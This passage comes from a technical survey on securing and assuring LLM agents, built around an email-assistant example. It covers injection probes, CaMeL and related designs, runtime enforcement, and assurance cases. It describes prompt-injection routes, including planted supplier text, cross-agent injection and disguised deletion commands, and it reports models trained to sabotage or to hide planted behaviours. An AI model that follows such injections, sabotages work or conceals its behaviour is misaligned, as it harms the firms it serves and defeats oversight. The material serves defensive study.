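A probe can get a high AUROC score by detecting something other than the injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built a classifier that took no input from the model. It used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts, yet it scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the usual test. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool result longer, so a probe can score well by recognising those moments. Testing on unfamiliar settings can't reveal a shortcut that works in both the training and the test data, although Dong and colleagues had taken good results on such tests as a sign that their probes relied less on such shortcuts.

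Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection and in one with harmless text in its place. They also trained new probes on examples that included harmless cases like these. The table shows the share of cases each probe flagged at the default threshold, as a median across six models.

| What the agent had just read | Usual probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Usual probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
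|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tool result without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| An attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

A good probe would flag only the cases in the last row. The new training removed most of the false alarms, but in new applications the probe missed 42% of the plain-text attacks. The supplier's planted sentence is a plain-text attack, since it is an ordinary request with no special formatting. A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks but raise more false alarms. For four of the six models, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the probe missed, which makes the 42% miss rate less serious than it looks.

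A simple word-based filter separated AgentDojo's attacks from the matching clean cases at least as well as the new probe, which reads the model's hidden states, although the filter did worse on plain-text attacks. Kale and Vishwanath did not test the probe against attackers who know about it, but they cite earlier work in which such attackers optimised their text until the hidden states looked harmless.

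The purchasing firm may not be able to use a probe. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the method requires access to activations, which rules out hosted and third-party models unless the provider runs the probe itself. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs probes itself in many of its products. Dong and colleagues found that a small open model could read other agents' logs and detect injections about as well as those agents' own probes, so the firm could run such a model on its agent's logs. Neither option would help with the over-helpful attachment, because that email contains no injection.

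### A blinded audit for planted sabotage

Auditors can also look for a flaw without knowing what it is, but a clean report means little unless they have shown they can find one. One test is to plant a flaw without telling the auditor what it is. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

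He classified all five correctly, and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97%. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, but he also found transcripts showing the sabotage. The automated agent's scores and overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged individual incriminating transcripts for the other two, but lost them when it summarized thousands of transcripts.

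This was an easy case because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The audit relied on what the models wrote and did, without examining their activations.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of evidence. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered activations did less well overall. They raised average success from 40.2%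 to 46.9% on some models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but made little difference on models that had learned it from example conversations.

An audit's success therefore depends on how the researchers planted the flaw, so it is risky to assume that audits will work equally well on flaws that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. A planted behaviour comes from narrow training aimed at producing it, so it may leave clearer traces than a habit learned in ordinary training, such as attaching supporting documents.

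The firm could check how well its testers find flaws by training a copy of an open model to attach contracts when a supplier mentions an audit, then giving them that copy among unaltered ones. If they miss the flaw, their clean report on the real assistant is weak evidence that it has none. Finding the flaw is less informative, because it shows only that they can find one of that strength, planted in that way.

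## What can the system around the model guarantee?

Code outside the model can guarantee that certain tool calls never happen, whatever the model reads or outputs, because the harness carries out every call and can refuse it. Using code to allow or block each proposed action under a fixed policy is called runtime enforcement. It lets the purchasing firm assume that a supplier will sometimes mislead the model, because the firm only has to show that the code enforcing a rule is correct, not that the model always obeys the rule. The model is then no longer part of the trusted computing base for that rule, and code review, static analysis and proof become useful again.

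The guarantee covers only rules that code can check against trusted data, such as the list of people in the correspondence. The rule on documents is harder to enforce than the rule on recipients, because the harness also has to detect whether a reply contains material from a confidential file.

### Rebuilding the email assistant with CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design that separates planning from reading outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and tests it with newer models. The firm could rebuild its email assistant on the CaMeL design in three steps.

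The first step is to fix the plan. A privileged model receives the manager's request and the tool descriptions, but no mail and no files. From "answer the supplier's question about delivery", it writes a complete program:

```python
mail  = latest_mail(sender="supplier")
terms = find_file("delivery arrangements")
date  = reader("Which date does the sender propose?", mail, returns=Date)
days  = reader("List the collection days.", terms, returns=list[Date])
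if date in days:
    body = f"{date} is fine."
else:
    body = f"We cannot take a delivery on {date}."
send_mail(to=mail.sender, body=body, attachments=[])
```

In the second step, the function `reader` gives the outside text to a different, quarantined model that has no tools. This model reads the supplier's whole email, including the planted sentence about the haulage contract. It may attempt to follow that sentence, but it can only return a value, and the program accepts only a date. The program's last line still sends no attachment.

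In the third step, CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Here, `date` comes from the supplier, while `terms` and `days` come from a confidential contract. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy. The firm's policy could forbid sending material from a confidential file to an outsider unless the manager named that file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an example in which an injection alters a recipient's address or a file name, but the label check can still block the transfer.

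The labels also stop the over-helpful attachment, which the fixed plan alone would not prevent. The privileged model reads no hostile text, but it could still interpret "answer" as including supporting documents and write `attachments=[terms]`. The plan would then be wrong even though it came entirely from trusted input. The interpreter would refuse the call because the file is confidential, the supplier is an outsider and the manager named no file.

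The same policy might block the correct reply. "14 May is fine" contains no words from the contract, but the program chose it by testing `days`. An interpreter that tracks only copied data would let the reply through, while one that also tracks conditions would label it confidential and refuse to send it. The second kind is safer, because a program could otherwise reveal a price through a series of yes-or-no answers, but it would require the firm to add an explicit exception for answers about collection days.

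### The guarantee and its cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues call an agent "CaMeL-secure" under a policy if it has control-flow integrity and the system enforces the policy on every tool call. Control-flow integrity means that every run follows a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. For the email assistant, the two conditions together mean that no email can add a step to the plan and no call can break the policy.

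The guarantee assumes that the manager's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the manager pastes the supplier's email into the request, the planted sentence reaches the privileged model. The interpreter and the labels must also be correct. A file server that marks the haulage contract as public would defeat the policy. The guarantee does not depend on how well either model resists prompt injection.

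Outside text can still affect what happens within the plan. For example, the supplier's date determines whether the program accepts or declines the delivery. The researchers call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation, because both branches were already in the plan.

A fixed plan makes some tasks harder to complete. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's results before it sees any, so every tool description had to include the format of the results. Even with this addition, agents completed fewer tasks on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialised agents. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss appears to shrink as models improve, averaging 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

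On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these experiments used an empty policy, so they tested the fixed plan but not the labels, and they don't show how many tasks the firm's rule on documents would block.

The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, one agent queried a database of job applicants, a coordinator had the result summarised, and a third agent was meant to send the summary to a colleague, Julie. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction did not change the coordinator's plan, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and added the outside email to its own plan.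 The system as a whole violated control-flow integrity even though each agent satisfied it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, this weakness affects any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that agents exchange into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The firm would need something similar if it divided its assistant into a file agent and a mail agent.

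### Six designs compared

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict what outside text can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six design patterns for doing this. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern limits the kinds of task an agent can do.

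| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot use what it finds to choose its next step |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Outside text can still change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
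| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only by reference, while a model without tools reads it | Outside text can corrupt the values that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model, as in CaMeL | Outside text can still alter what the program sends |
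| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | It addresses injections in the user's prompt, and other outside text needs a separate defence |

For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues select plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. Plan-then-execute is the simplest, but its protection depends on what the plan fixes in advance. In their example, the plan fixes the recipient of an email and leaves the body blank until the agent has read the calendar. If the firm's plan also left the attachment list blank, the supplier's planted sentence could influence which files the agent attaches. If the plan fixed the list as empty, the sentence could change only the text of the reply. That text could still contain the haulage rates, so code-then-execute with labels is the safest of the three for this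 assistant.

The action selector offers the strongest protection against text in tool results, because the model never reads that text. This design would suit a narrower product, such as one that only confirms or declines dates through fixed forms. Such a product may cover most of the firm's correspondence with suppliers.

### Checking calls while the agent works

CaMeL plans before the agent has read any tool results. Other systems let the model choose each tool call after reading the previous result, as usual, and check each call as the model makes it.

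FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness. It treats the model's output as depending on the whole prompt, so every call after the supplier's email arrives counts as influenced by the supplier, and a strict policy would block most replies. To avoid this, FIDES can keep a tool result outside the prompt and give the model only a name for it, much as the dual LLM pattern does.

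Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls privileges call by call. Its rules specify which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. For the manager's request about 14 May, the firm could use a rule like this:

```
allow send_mail  if  to == supplier  and  attachments == []
```

The rule gives the same result every time and blocks the contract whether the model obeyed the supplier or was over-helpful. Writing a rule narrow enough for each request is difficult. If an LLM derives the rule from the manager's words, it could interpret "answer" to include supporting documents and permit the attachment.

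*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such checks have to happen at the moment of the call. In its example, a mail add-on's code always sends whatever text the model supplies. One version's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while another's tell it to copy in a password. Both versions have the same code, so reviewing it before installation cannot distinguish them. A check just before the call can inspect the actual text and recipient.

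The PACE system first freezes the call's arguments so that nothing can change them during the check. It then uses a record of earlier data flows to examine whether untrusted or protected data could have reached the call. It also checks whether the user's request authorises the call's particular effect. That authority comes only from the authenticated request, so text that the model generates cannot extend it.

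PACE searches the arguments for protected values, including in a fixed set of encodings. The search deliberately excludes paraphrases, translations and values split into fragments. It could miss the haulage rates if the model described them in words, so the firm would depend on the other checks to stop that message.

In tests on eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. The agents lost at most three percentage points of usefulness. A small adaptive search failed against all 30 of its targets, which by the earlier formula for clean runs is compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%. The proofs behind the formal guarantee don't cover the tested version, which can restore a call that one of the checks had blocked, or repair a call and run it without checking it again. The test results therefore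 don't confirm the guarantee.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which enforces rules about the order of events. It converts each contract into a finite-state machine. For the firm's rule on documents, the machine moves from "not asked" to "asked" when the manager requests the document. If the model tries to send the document before then, ContrAgent blocks the call, because no later event could correct the violation.

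Blocking can guarantee that the assistant never takes a forbidden action, but it can't guarantee that the assistant completes a required task, such as eventually answering every supplier. The assistant might still reply later, so there is no single call to block. ContrAgent keeps the contract open and reports a failure only if the session ends without a reply.

Each contract also states what the agent may assume about its surroundings, for example that the file server correctly reports which files are confidential. This lets the firm distinguish a fault in the server from a fault in the agent. The firm can use the same contracts to grade recorded test runs and to block live calls. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent was competitive with LLM judges and other safeguards on four benchmarks, though not clearly more accurate. Its verdicts are reproducible, and each live check is faster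 by orders of magnitude.

### Making the agent prove each call

A fixed list of permitted calls can forbid actions that would have been safe. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the owner instead states what must remain true, and the agent submits with each call a mathematical proof that the call keeps it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. With a travel budget of €2,000, for example, the agent can make payments of any size in any order, as long as it proves each time that the total will stay within the budget. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, while the Airlock only has to check it, which is easy.

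Leaving aside delays while the Airlock checks the proof, the agent has to prove this statement:

```
For every state that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the contract:
    the tool's description covers this call, and
    every state that can occur during the call also satisfies the contract.
```

The agent often has only partial information about the situation, so the proof has to cover every possibility the agent can't rule out. For a simple tool that sends document *d* to recipient *r*, the statement to be proved is simply that the pair (*d*, *r*) is on the list of permitted disclosures. If the list does not pair the haulage contract with the supplier, the statement is false and the Airlock will not accept any proof of it.

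The main theorem states that the intended protection holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs. It has seven assumptions:

| Assumption | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements |
| Coverage | Each tool's description includes everything that can happen during a call, including changes from outside |
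| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own actions keep it in one |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified and executes exactly the call whose proof it checked |
| Fidelity | The system's records match the world, so that every document sent appears in the log |
| Adequacy | Keeping to the written clauses actually gives the protection that the owner wants |
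| Isolation | The agent can affect the outside world only through calls that the Airlock has checked |

None of these requires the agent to be honest, careful or resistant to prompt injection. The guarantee depends instead on the description of the tools, the records and the contract. If the firm's log lists only attachments, the assistant could type the haulage rates into a reply and the log would not show the disclosure. The fidelity assumption would then be false, and the theorem would not apply.

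Ciliberto and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their travel example by hiding a passport's contents from the agent, which can only ask the Airlock to send the passport to an approved consulate. The email assistant has to read the contract to answer, so it can't work this way unless another tool extracts the collection days. If its model runs on a provider's servers, the provider also receives everything the model reads, even when each tool call needs a proof.

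The researchers have checked their proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. They have not evaluated whether agents can find the required proofs quickly enough, or whether firms can write contracts that accurately express their intentions. The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent will complete its task. If the agent finds no acceptable proof, it does no harm through its tools, but it also doesn't answer the supplier.

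### Approval rules in a prompt and in code

Separation of duties is the old internal-control principle that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive action. A firm could try to apply it by telling the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) compares that instruction with a system that enforces approval in code.

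For the prompt-based version, Jing gave three models the same instruction and asked each to judge 150 proposed actions, five times per action. Some actions were harmless, some were plainly dangerous, and others were disguised dangerous commands, such as a deletion that used an alternative form of the file's name. At temperature zero, the five judgments agreed for only 48.7% to 71.3% of actions, depending on the model.

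In the code-based version, a policy gate decides whether to allow each action, a separate executor runs only the actions the gate approves, and an auditor reviews the log. The operating system's sandbox also limits which files the agent can change.

| System | Harmless actions not carried out | Disguised attacks permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with the prompt | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 53 of 59 (89.8%) |
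| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the prompt | 0 of 30 | 56 of 59 (94.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra with the prompt | 0 of 30 | 59 of 59 (100%) |
| Rules in code, with the sandbox | 6 of 54 (11.1%) | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

The difference is large, but the prompt would look better if a person answered the model's requests for approval. Jing assumes that the agent approves its own requests, so asking counts as permission. A model that followed the instruction and asked about a disguised deletion is therefore counted as failing. The same convention hides the inconvenience to users. DeepSeek asked for confirmation in 62.7% of calls on harmless actions, and these count as carried out. The table is most relevant to agents that work without supervision. The models and the code were also tested on different sets of cases, so the percentages are not a matched comparison.

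Much of the protection came from the sandbox. With no checks, 98.3% of the disguised attacks succeeded. A gate that examined the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, the full set of approval rules reduced it to 30.8%, and adding the sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The gate had to recognise each disguise, whereas the sandbox could refuse a forbidden file change however the agent had worded the command. The email assistant's equivalent is a token that opens only the purchasing folder, which limits the damage even if a rule in the harness fails.

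The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The rate was similar, but none of the five were among those the simulation predicted.

### Harm that correct enforcement permits

Even a perfect enforcer applies whatever policy it receives, so it reproduces any mistake in the requirement, such as a rule that covers only attachments.

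An attacker can also do harm through calls that the policy should permit. In the rebuilt assistant, the supplier's text could make the quarantined model return 15 May instead of 14 May, and the assistant would then answer a question about the wrong date. The reply would go to the right person with no attachment, and every label would be correct. If the firm used that answer to schedule a lorry, the mistake could be costly.

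The text the assistant shows the manager is also a risk. Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the day's mail, and a supplier's message makes the quarantined model write that the finance department has approved new bank details. No tool call breaks a rule, but the manager may pay the wrong account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore want neither an agent's tool calls nor its output to create later risks. Showing the source beside each statement would help, because the manager could see that the claim of approval came from a supplier.

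Approval requests depend on the manager's judgment in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Jing's sandbox refuses wider access when nobody is present to grant it. In ordinary use, however, the agent can ask a person for access, and Jing did not test whether an agent could persuade someone to agree.

Stricter enforcement also means the assistant completes less legitimate work. If the supplier asks the firm to copy in its warehouse, a plan written before the email arrived has no step for that. Jing's system refused six harmless actions, all involving files outside the area the sandbox let the agent change. The gate had approved them under a wider list of folders, so the firm can reduce such refusals by making its rules and access permissions match.

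### How to test that a forbidden call is impossible

An attack can fail in a test because the model did not attempt the forbidden call or because the system blocked it. Only the second result is evidence about the system. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so its runs cannot show whether CaMeL works. The firm might likewise see every attack fail in its own tests, switch to a weaker model and discover that the system had never blocked anything.

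The firm can test the enforcer by replacing the model with a script that makes forbidden calls directly. The script would try to write to a stranger, attach the haulage contract, change a message after the manager has approved it, and use one approval twice. The testers should check the mock inboxes to see what arrived, because the harness's log may be wrong. They should then repeat the calls with enforcement switched off. If a call still fails, something else stopped it, so its failure in the first run is not evidence that the enforcer works.

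Jing ran this kind of comparison for the sandbox. In 88 usable pairs of runs, 45 commands were refused with the sandbox but executed without it, and none changed the other way. Jing separately recorded the five commands that the agent itself had declined. The tests also exposed a gap in the sandbox, which blocked the deletion of a file outside the permitted folder on the same disk volume but allowed it without a warning on another volume.

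Four bugs in Jing's own code came to light through tests, and none through design review:

- An undefined variable made the gate reject every request of two types, which looked like strictness.
- The approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could swap the file after approval.
- An agent could use the same approval more than once.
- The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once, from about 10% with two processes to 31% with eight.

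The first bug shows why the script also needs legitimate calls that the enforcer should allow. The firm should also cause faults deliberately, for example by deleting the policy file, and confirm that the assistant then sends nothing. Jing's system refused to act in 87.5% of such tests, so it could still act after some faults.

Repeating the same call thousands of times adds little when the enforcer is ordinary deterministic code. Testing different calls and other routes to the same result, such as a calendar invitation with an attachment, is more useful. Static analysis can help by searching for paths to the mail server that skip the check. The decision itself may be simple enough to test completely. If the rule on documents depends only on four yes-or-no facts (whether the recipient is an outsider, the file is a company document, the manager asked for it, and the manager withdrew the request),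 there are 16 combinations. The firm can test them all in a few seconds, but it has to test separately whether the harness gets those four facts right.

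## How is the evidence combined and kept valid?

An assurance case combines evidence by attaching each piece to the part of a claim that it supports. By now the purchasing firm could have a reviewed harness, a fully tested rule on attachments, several thousand clean runs of the email assistant and a log of its tool calls. None of these alone shows that confidential files stay inside the firm, and converting them all to percentages and multiplying would be misleading. The firm also has to know which evidence to replace when it changes the model, the prompt or anything else in the system.

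### An assurance case for the email assistant

An assurance case has a claim, a setting, an argument, evidence and a list of doubts. For the email assistant, the claim could be that, unless the manager asked for it, no outsider receives a confidential file or any information from one except the collection days. The exception for collection days lets the assistant answer the question about 14 May.

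The setting specifies the system and conditions that the claim covers. Here, the system is one version of the model with one prompt, tools for reading mail, searching files and sending mail, and a harness that checks every outgoing message. The token opens only the purchasing folder. Suppliers may write anything in their emails, but they can't log in as the manager or change files on the server. The firm must also decide whether the company that hosts the model is an outsider, since that company receives every file the model reads. Suppose the firm accepts this and treats the host as an insider.

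The argument is that confidential information can leave only in a message the assistant sends, so the claim holds if all of these narrower claims are true:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every outgoing message passes through the check | Code review and static analysis of the harness | There may be another route out, such as a calendar invitation |
| The check refuses every forbidden attachment | A test of all 16 combinations of the facts it uses, which amounts to a proof | The rule may differ from what the firm wants |
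| The facts it uses are correct | Review of the file labels and of how the harness records the manager's requests | Someone may save a confidential file without a label |
| The text of a reply reveals nothing else that is confidential (weakest) | 3,000 clean runs on ordinary emails, plus adversarial tests | A supplier may find a wording that nobody tried, and the judge may miss a paraphrase |
| The system in use is the one the firm examined | Monitoring of versions, settings and blocked calls | The provider may change the model without notice |

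The claim about the text of replies is the weakest because it is the only one that depends on what the model writes. The clean runs cover ordinary emails, not attacks by a determined supplier. The overall claim holds only if every sub-claim is true, so a more thorough code review would not make up for this weakness.

The firm could narrow the claim to attachments and accept the remaining risk. It could also move the collection days to a separate file and block the assistant's access to the contract, so that the model never reads the haulage rates. Blocking access would strengthen the claim more than another 3,000 runs, as the table shows.

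Whoever approves the release should see the remaining doubts. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which runs a certification scheme for agents, recommends a similar record in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* asks for a written conclusion that covers the system and its operating limits, the tests, the remaining risks, the person accountable for the decision and the events that require a new assessment. It adds that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether the configured system is under control.

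### Why the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the firm puts three filters in front of the model, and each misses 10% of planted instructions. If the filters fail independently, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all fail on the same attacks, together they still miss 10%. The separate miss rates are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies. An attacker who searches for text that passes all three filters is looking for these shared failures.

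Dependence matters much less when every component has to work. Suppose the firm splits the assistant into a file agent, which finds the collection days, and a mail agent, which writes the reply. Bhardwaj and colleagues give conditions for combining two such behavioural contracts. The file agent's guaranteed output must have the form the mail agent requires and meet its preconditions. The two sets of rules must not conflict, and the output must still be acceptable after the file agent has recovered from a lapse.

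These conditions are enough if both agents always keep their contracts. If they keep them only with some probability, the usual bound for the pair is:

```
p_pair ≥ p_file × p_mail × p_handoff
```

If the two agents and the handoff between them each succeed 99% of the time, the formula gives 97.03% for the whole system. It assumes that, after a good handoff, the mail agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the file agent. Without that assumption, the system works between 97% and 99% of the time. The low end applies if the three failures never coincide, because their rates then add up to 3%, and the high end applies if they always coincide.

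Most of the firm's percentages will be limits from tests, so any of them could be wrong. If each 99% is a lower limit with 95% confidence, the chance that all three limits are correct could be as low as 85%. To have 95% confidence in the combined result, the firm needs about 98.3% confidence in each limit, which takes 408 clean runs per component instead of 299.

Some evidence can't be given a meaningful percentage. After the test of 16 combinations, the remaining doubt is whether the firm chose the right rule, and a figure such as "99%" for that would be made up.

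### How often do two agents fail together?

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often agents fail together by running 18,000 tasks in which one agent passed its work to another. The tasks included applying a refund policy and checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored every result. In the 6,000 tasks where both agents used Mistral Small 24B, the first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Both failed in 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did.

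The same data show that multiplying can err in either direction. If the task needs both agents to succeed, multiplying their success rates predicts 38.1%, but both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, so the prediction errs on the safe side. If the second agent is instead there to catch the first one's mistakes, the firm would expect both agents to fail on about 15% of tasks, when the true share is more than twice that.

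Some of the overlap could come from the second agent inheriting the first one's errors. Inherited errors can't explain all of it, because agents that worked separately on the same task also tended to fail together. With two copies of the same model, both failed on about 84% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap, though not by much. In the original two-agent arrangement, it fell from 90% to 74% with another model from the same company and to 79% with one from a different company. The same-company replacement was a weaker model that failed many more tasks on its own, which lowered the overlap, so the 74% figure doesn't show that staying with one company is better. After correcting for this, the researchers found no consistent benefit from choosing the different model from another company rather than the same one.

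All the main results come from mid-sized models on retail and financial tasks, without attackers. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one. Still, the results are a good reason not to count a second copy of the email assistant's model as an independent reviewer. The firm should test the assistant and its reviewer on the same planted leaks and count how many get past both. A check in code that refuses attachments is likely to add more protection than the reviewer, because it doesn't interpret the email.

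When the firm can test the whole system, it should count the complete runs that succeed, which requires no assumption about how the parts depend on each other. If it has results only for the individual parts, tested on the same tasks, it can use a more cautious calculation from Bhardwaj and colleagues. This finds the lowest overall success rate under any pattern of joint success that fits the data, allowing for sampling error.

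One test of the method used four agents that each attempted the same 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them. Using only the results for single agents and pairs, the method could guarantee that all four would succeed on at least 24.6%. Adding the results for groups of three raised this to 41.2%. The guarantee is still below the observed rate because the method assumes nothing about dependence between the agents. The calculation also doubles in size with each added component, so it isn't practical for a system with fifty components.

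Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can give an incorrect lower limit. In a simulation, the data violated the model's assumptions in a way that could not be detected by checking components singly or in pairs. The model's nominal 95% lower limit was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks but in only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data made the estimate more precise around the wrong value.

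### Three layers with linked guarantees

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to link such guarantees. In an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees a result as long as its inputs meet a stated condition. Each layer's guarantee supplies the condition that the next layer needs.

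In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave residents alone during rest periods. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks its plan against the request and the home's rules. The operational layer uses sensor data to check whether the robot is approved for current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer limits the robot's speed and force while it acts.

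The chance that a run is safe is:

```
P(safe) = P(user layer holds)
        × P(operational layer holds, given that the user layer held)
        × P(functional layer holds, given that both earlier layers held)
```

This multiplication is valid whether or not the layers are independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier results. With illustrative values of 95%, 94% and 96%, it gives 85.7%. To estimate these factors, however, the firm would have to follow the same runs through all three layers, and it could then simply count the runs in which all three held. The breakdown is mainly useful for finding which layer lets the most failures through.

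Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It is meant to give a minimum for the chance of a safe run, using the rate at which each layer fails and the rate at which each pair fails together. In the paper's example it gives 83.0%, which can't be a minimum because the exact value from the same failure rates is 82.6%. A run in which all three layers fail appears in all three pairs, so the formula adds it back once too often. Using only two of the pairs gives a valid minimum of 81.0%. The paper's two exact calculations, 82.6% and 85.7%, also disagree, so its illustrative numbers can't all describe the same robot.

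Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments, and their claim that three layers are "structurally required" is too strong for the email assistant. Their proof assumes the three checks need information that becomes available at three different times. That is reasonable for a robot, which keeps producing new data as it moves. But the email assistant sends a message in a single step, so the harness can check the file's label and the exact tool call at the same moment. The proof also treats any single component that runs the checks in sequence as three hidden layers, so a working single-component system could never count against the claim.

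The design is still useful because it makes each layer's assumptions explicit. The researchers also recommend that at least one layer not depend on the planning LLM, so that a single model failure can't defeat every layer. But they focus on safety and say little about attackers.

### Which changes invalidate which evidence?

The numbers from both composition methods apply only to particular versions of the models. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that a model upgrade invalidates their guarantee, and Bensalem and colleagues would re-estimate every probability from new runs. MITRE advises retesting after a change of model, but other changes also matter for an agent. The table applies the same reasoning to the email assistant.

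| What changes | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model version | All behavioural tests, and measurements of how often model-based checks fail together | Code review, and tests of the check with scripted calls |
| Prompt | Behavioural tests, with and without attacks | Code review, and tests of the check with scripted calls |
| Tool, including its description | The search for unchecked routes, scripted calls to the tool, and behavioural tests | The test of 16 combinations, if the rule stays the same |
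| Permission | Review of what the token opens, and behavioural tests with the newly available files | Code review of the harness |
| Data source | Review of file labels, and behavioural tests with text from the new source | The test of 16 combinations, if the rule stays the same |

A change that widens the assistant's permissions is easy to overlook because it alters neither the code nor the prompt. If the assistant could open only the purchasing folder during its 3,000 clean runs, those runs are no evidence of what it would do with the board paper once an administrator gives it access to the whole drive.

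AIUC also lists changes to memory, approval thresholds, hosting and the system's purpose, as well as outside events such as a new threat. It prefers a targeted reassessment over a full one where the firm can show which parts the change leaves unaffected. The assurance case helps the firm show this because it already ties each piece of evidence to a sub-claim. For example, if the manager's approval message gets a new layout, the firm needs to examine approvals again but can keep the results of its search for unchecked mail routes.

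This only works if the firm knows something has changed. It can require the model's provider to give notice, and run the same set of emails every night and compare the results. With fifty emails a night, it would probably notice within days if unrequested attachments rose from 1% to 20%, but it could easily take weeks to notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%.

### What can logs and incident reports add after release?

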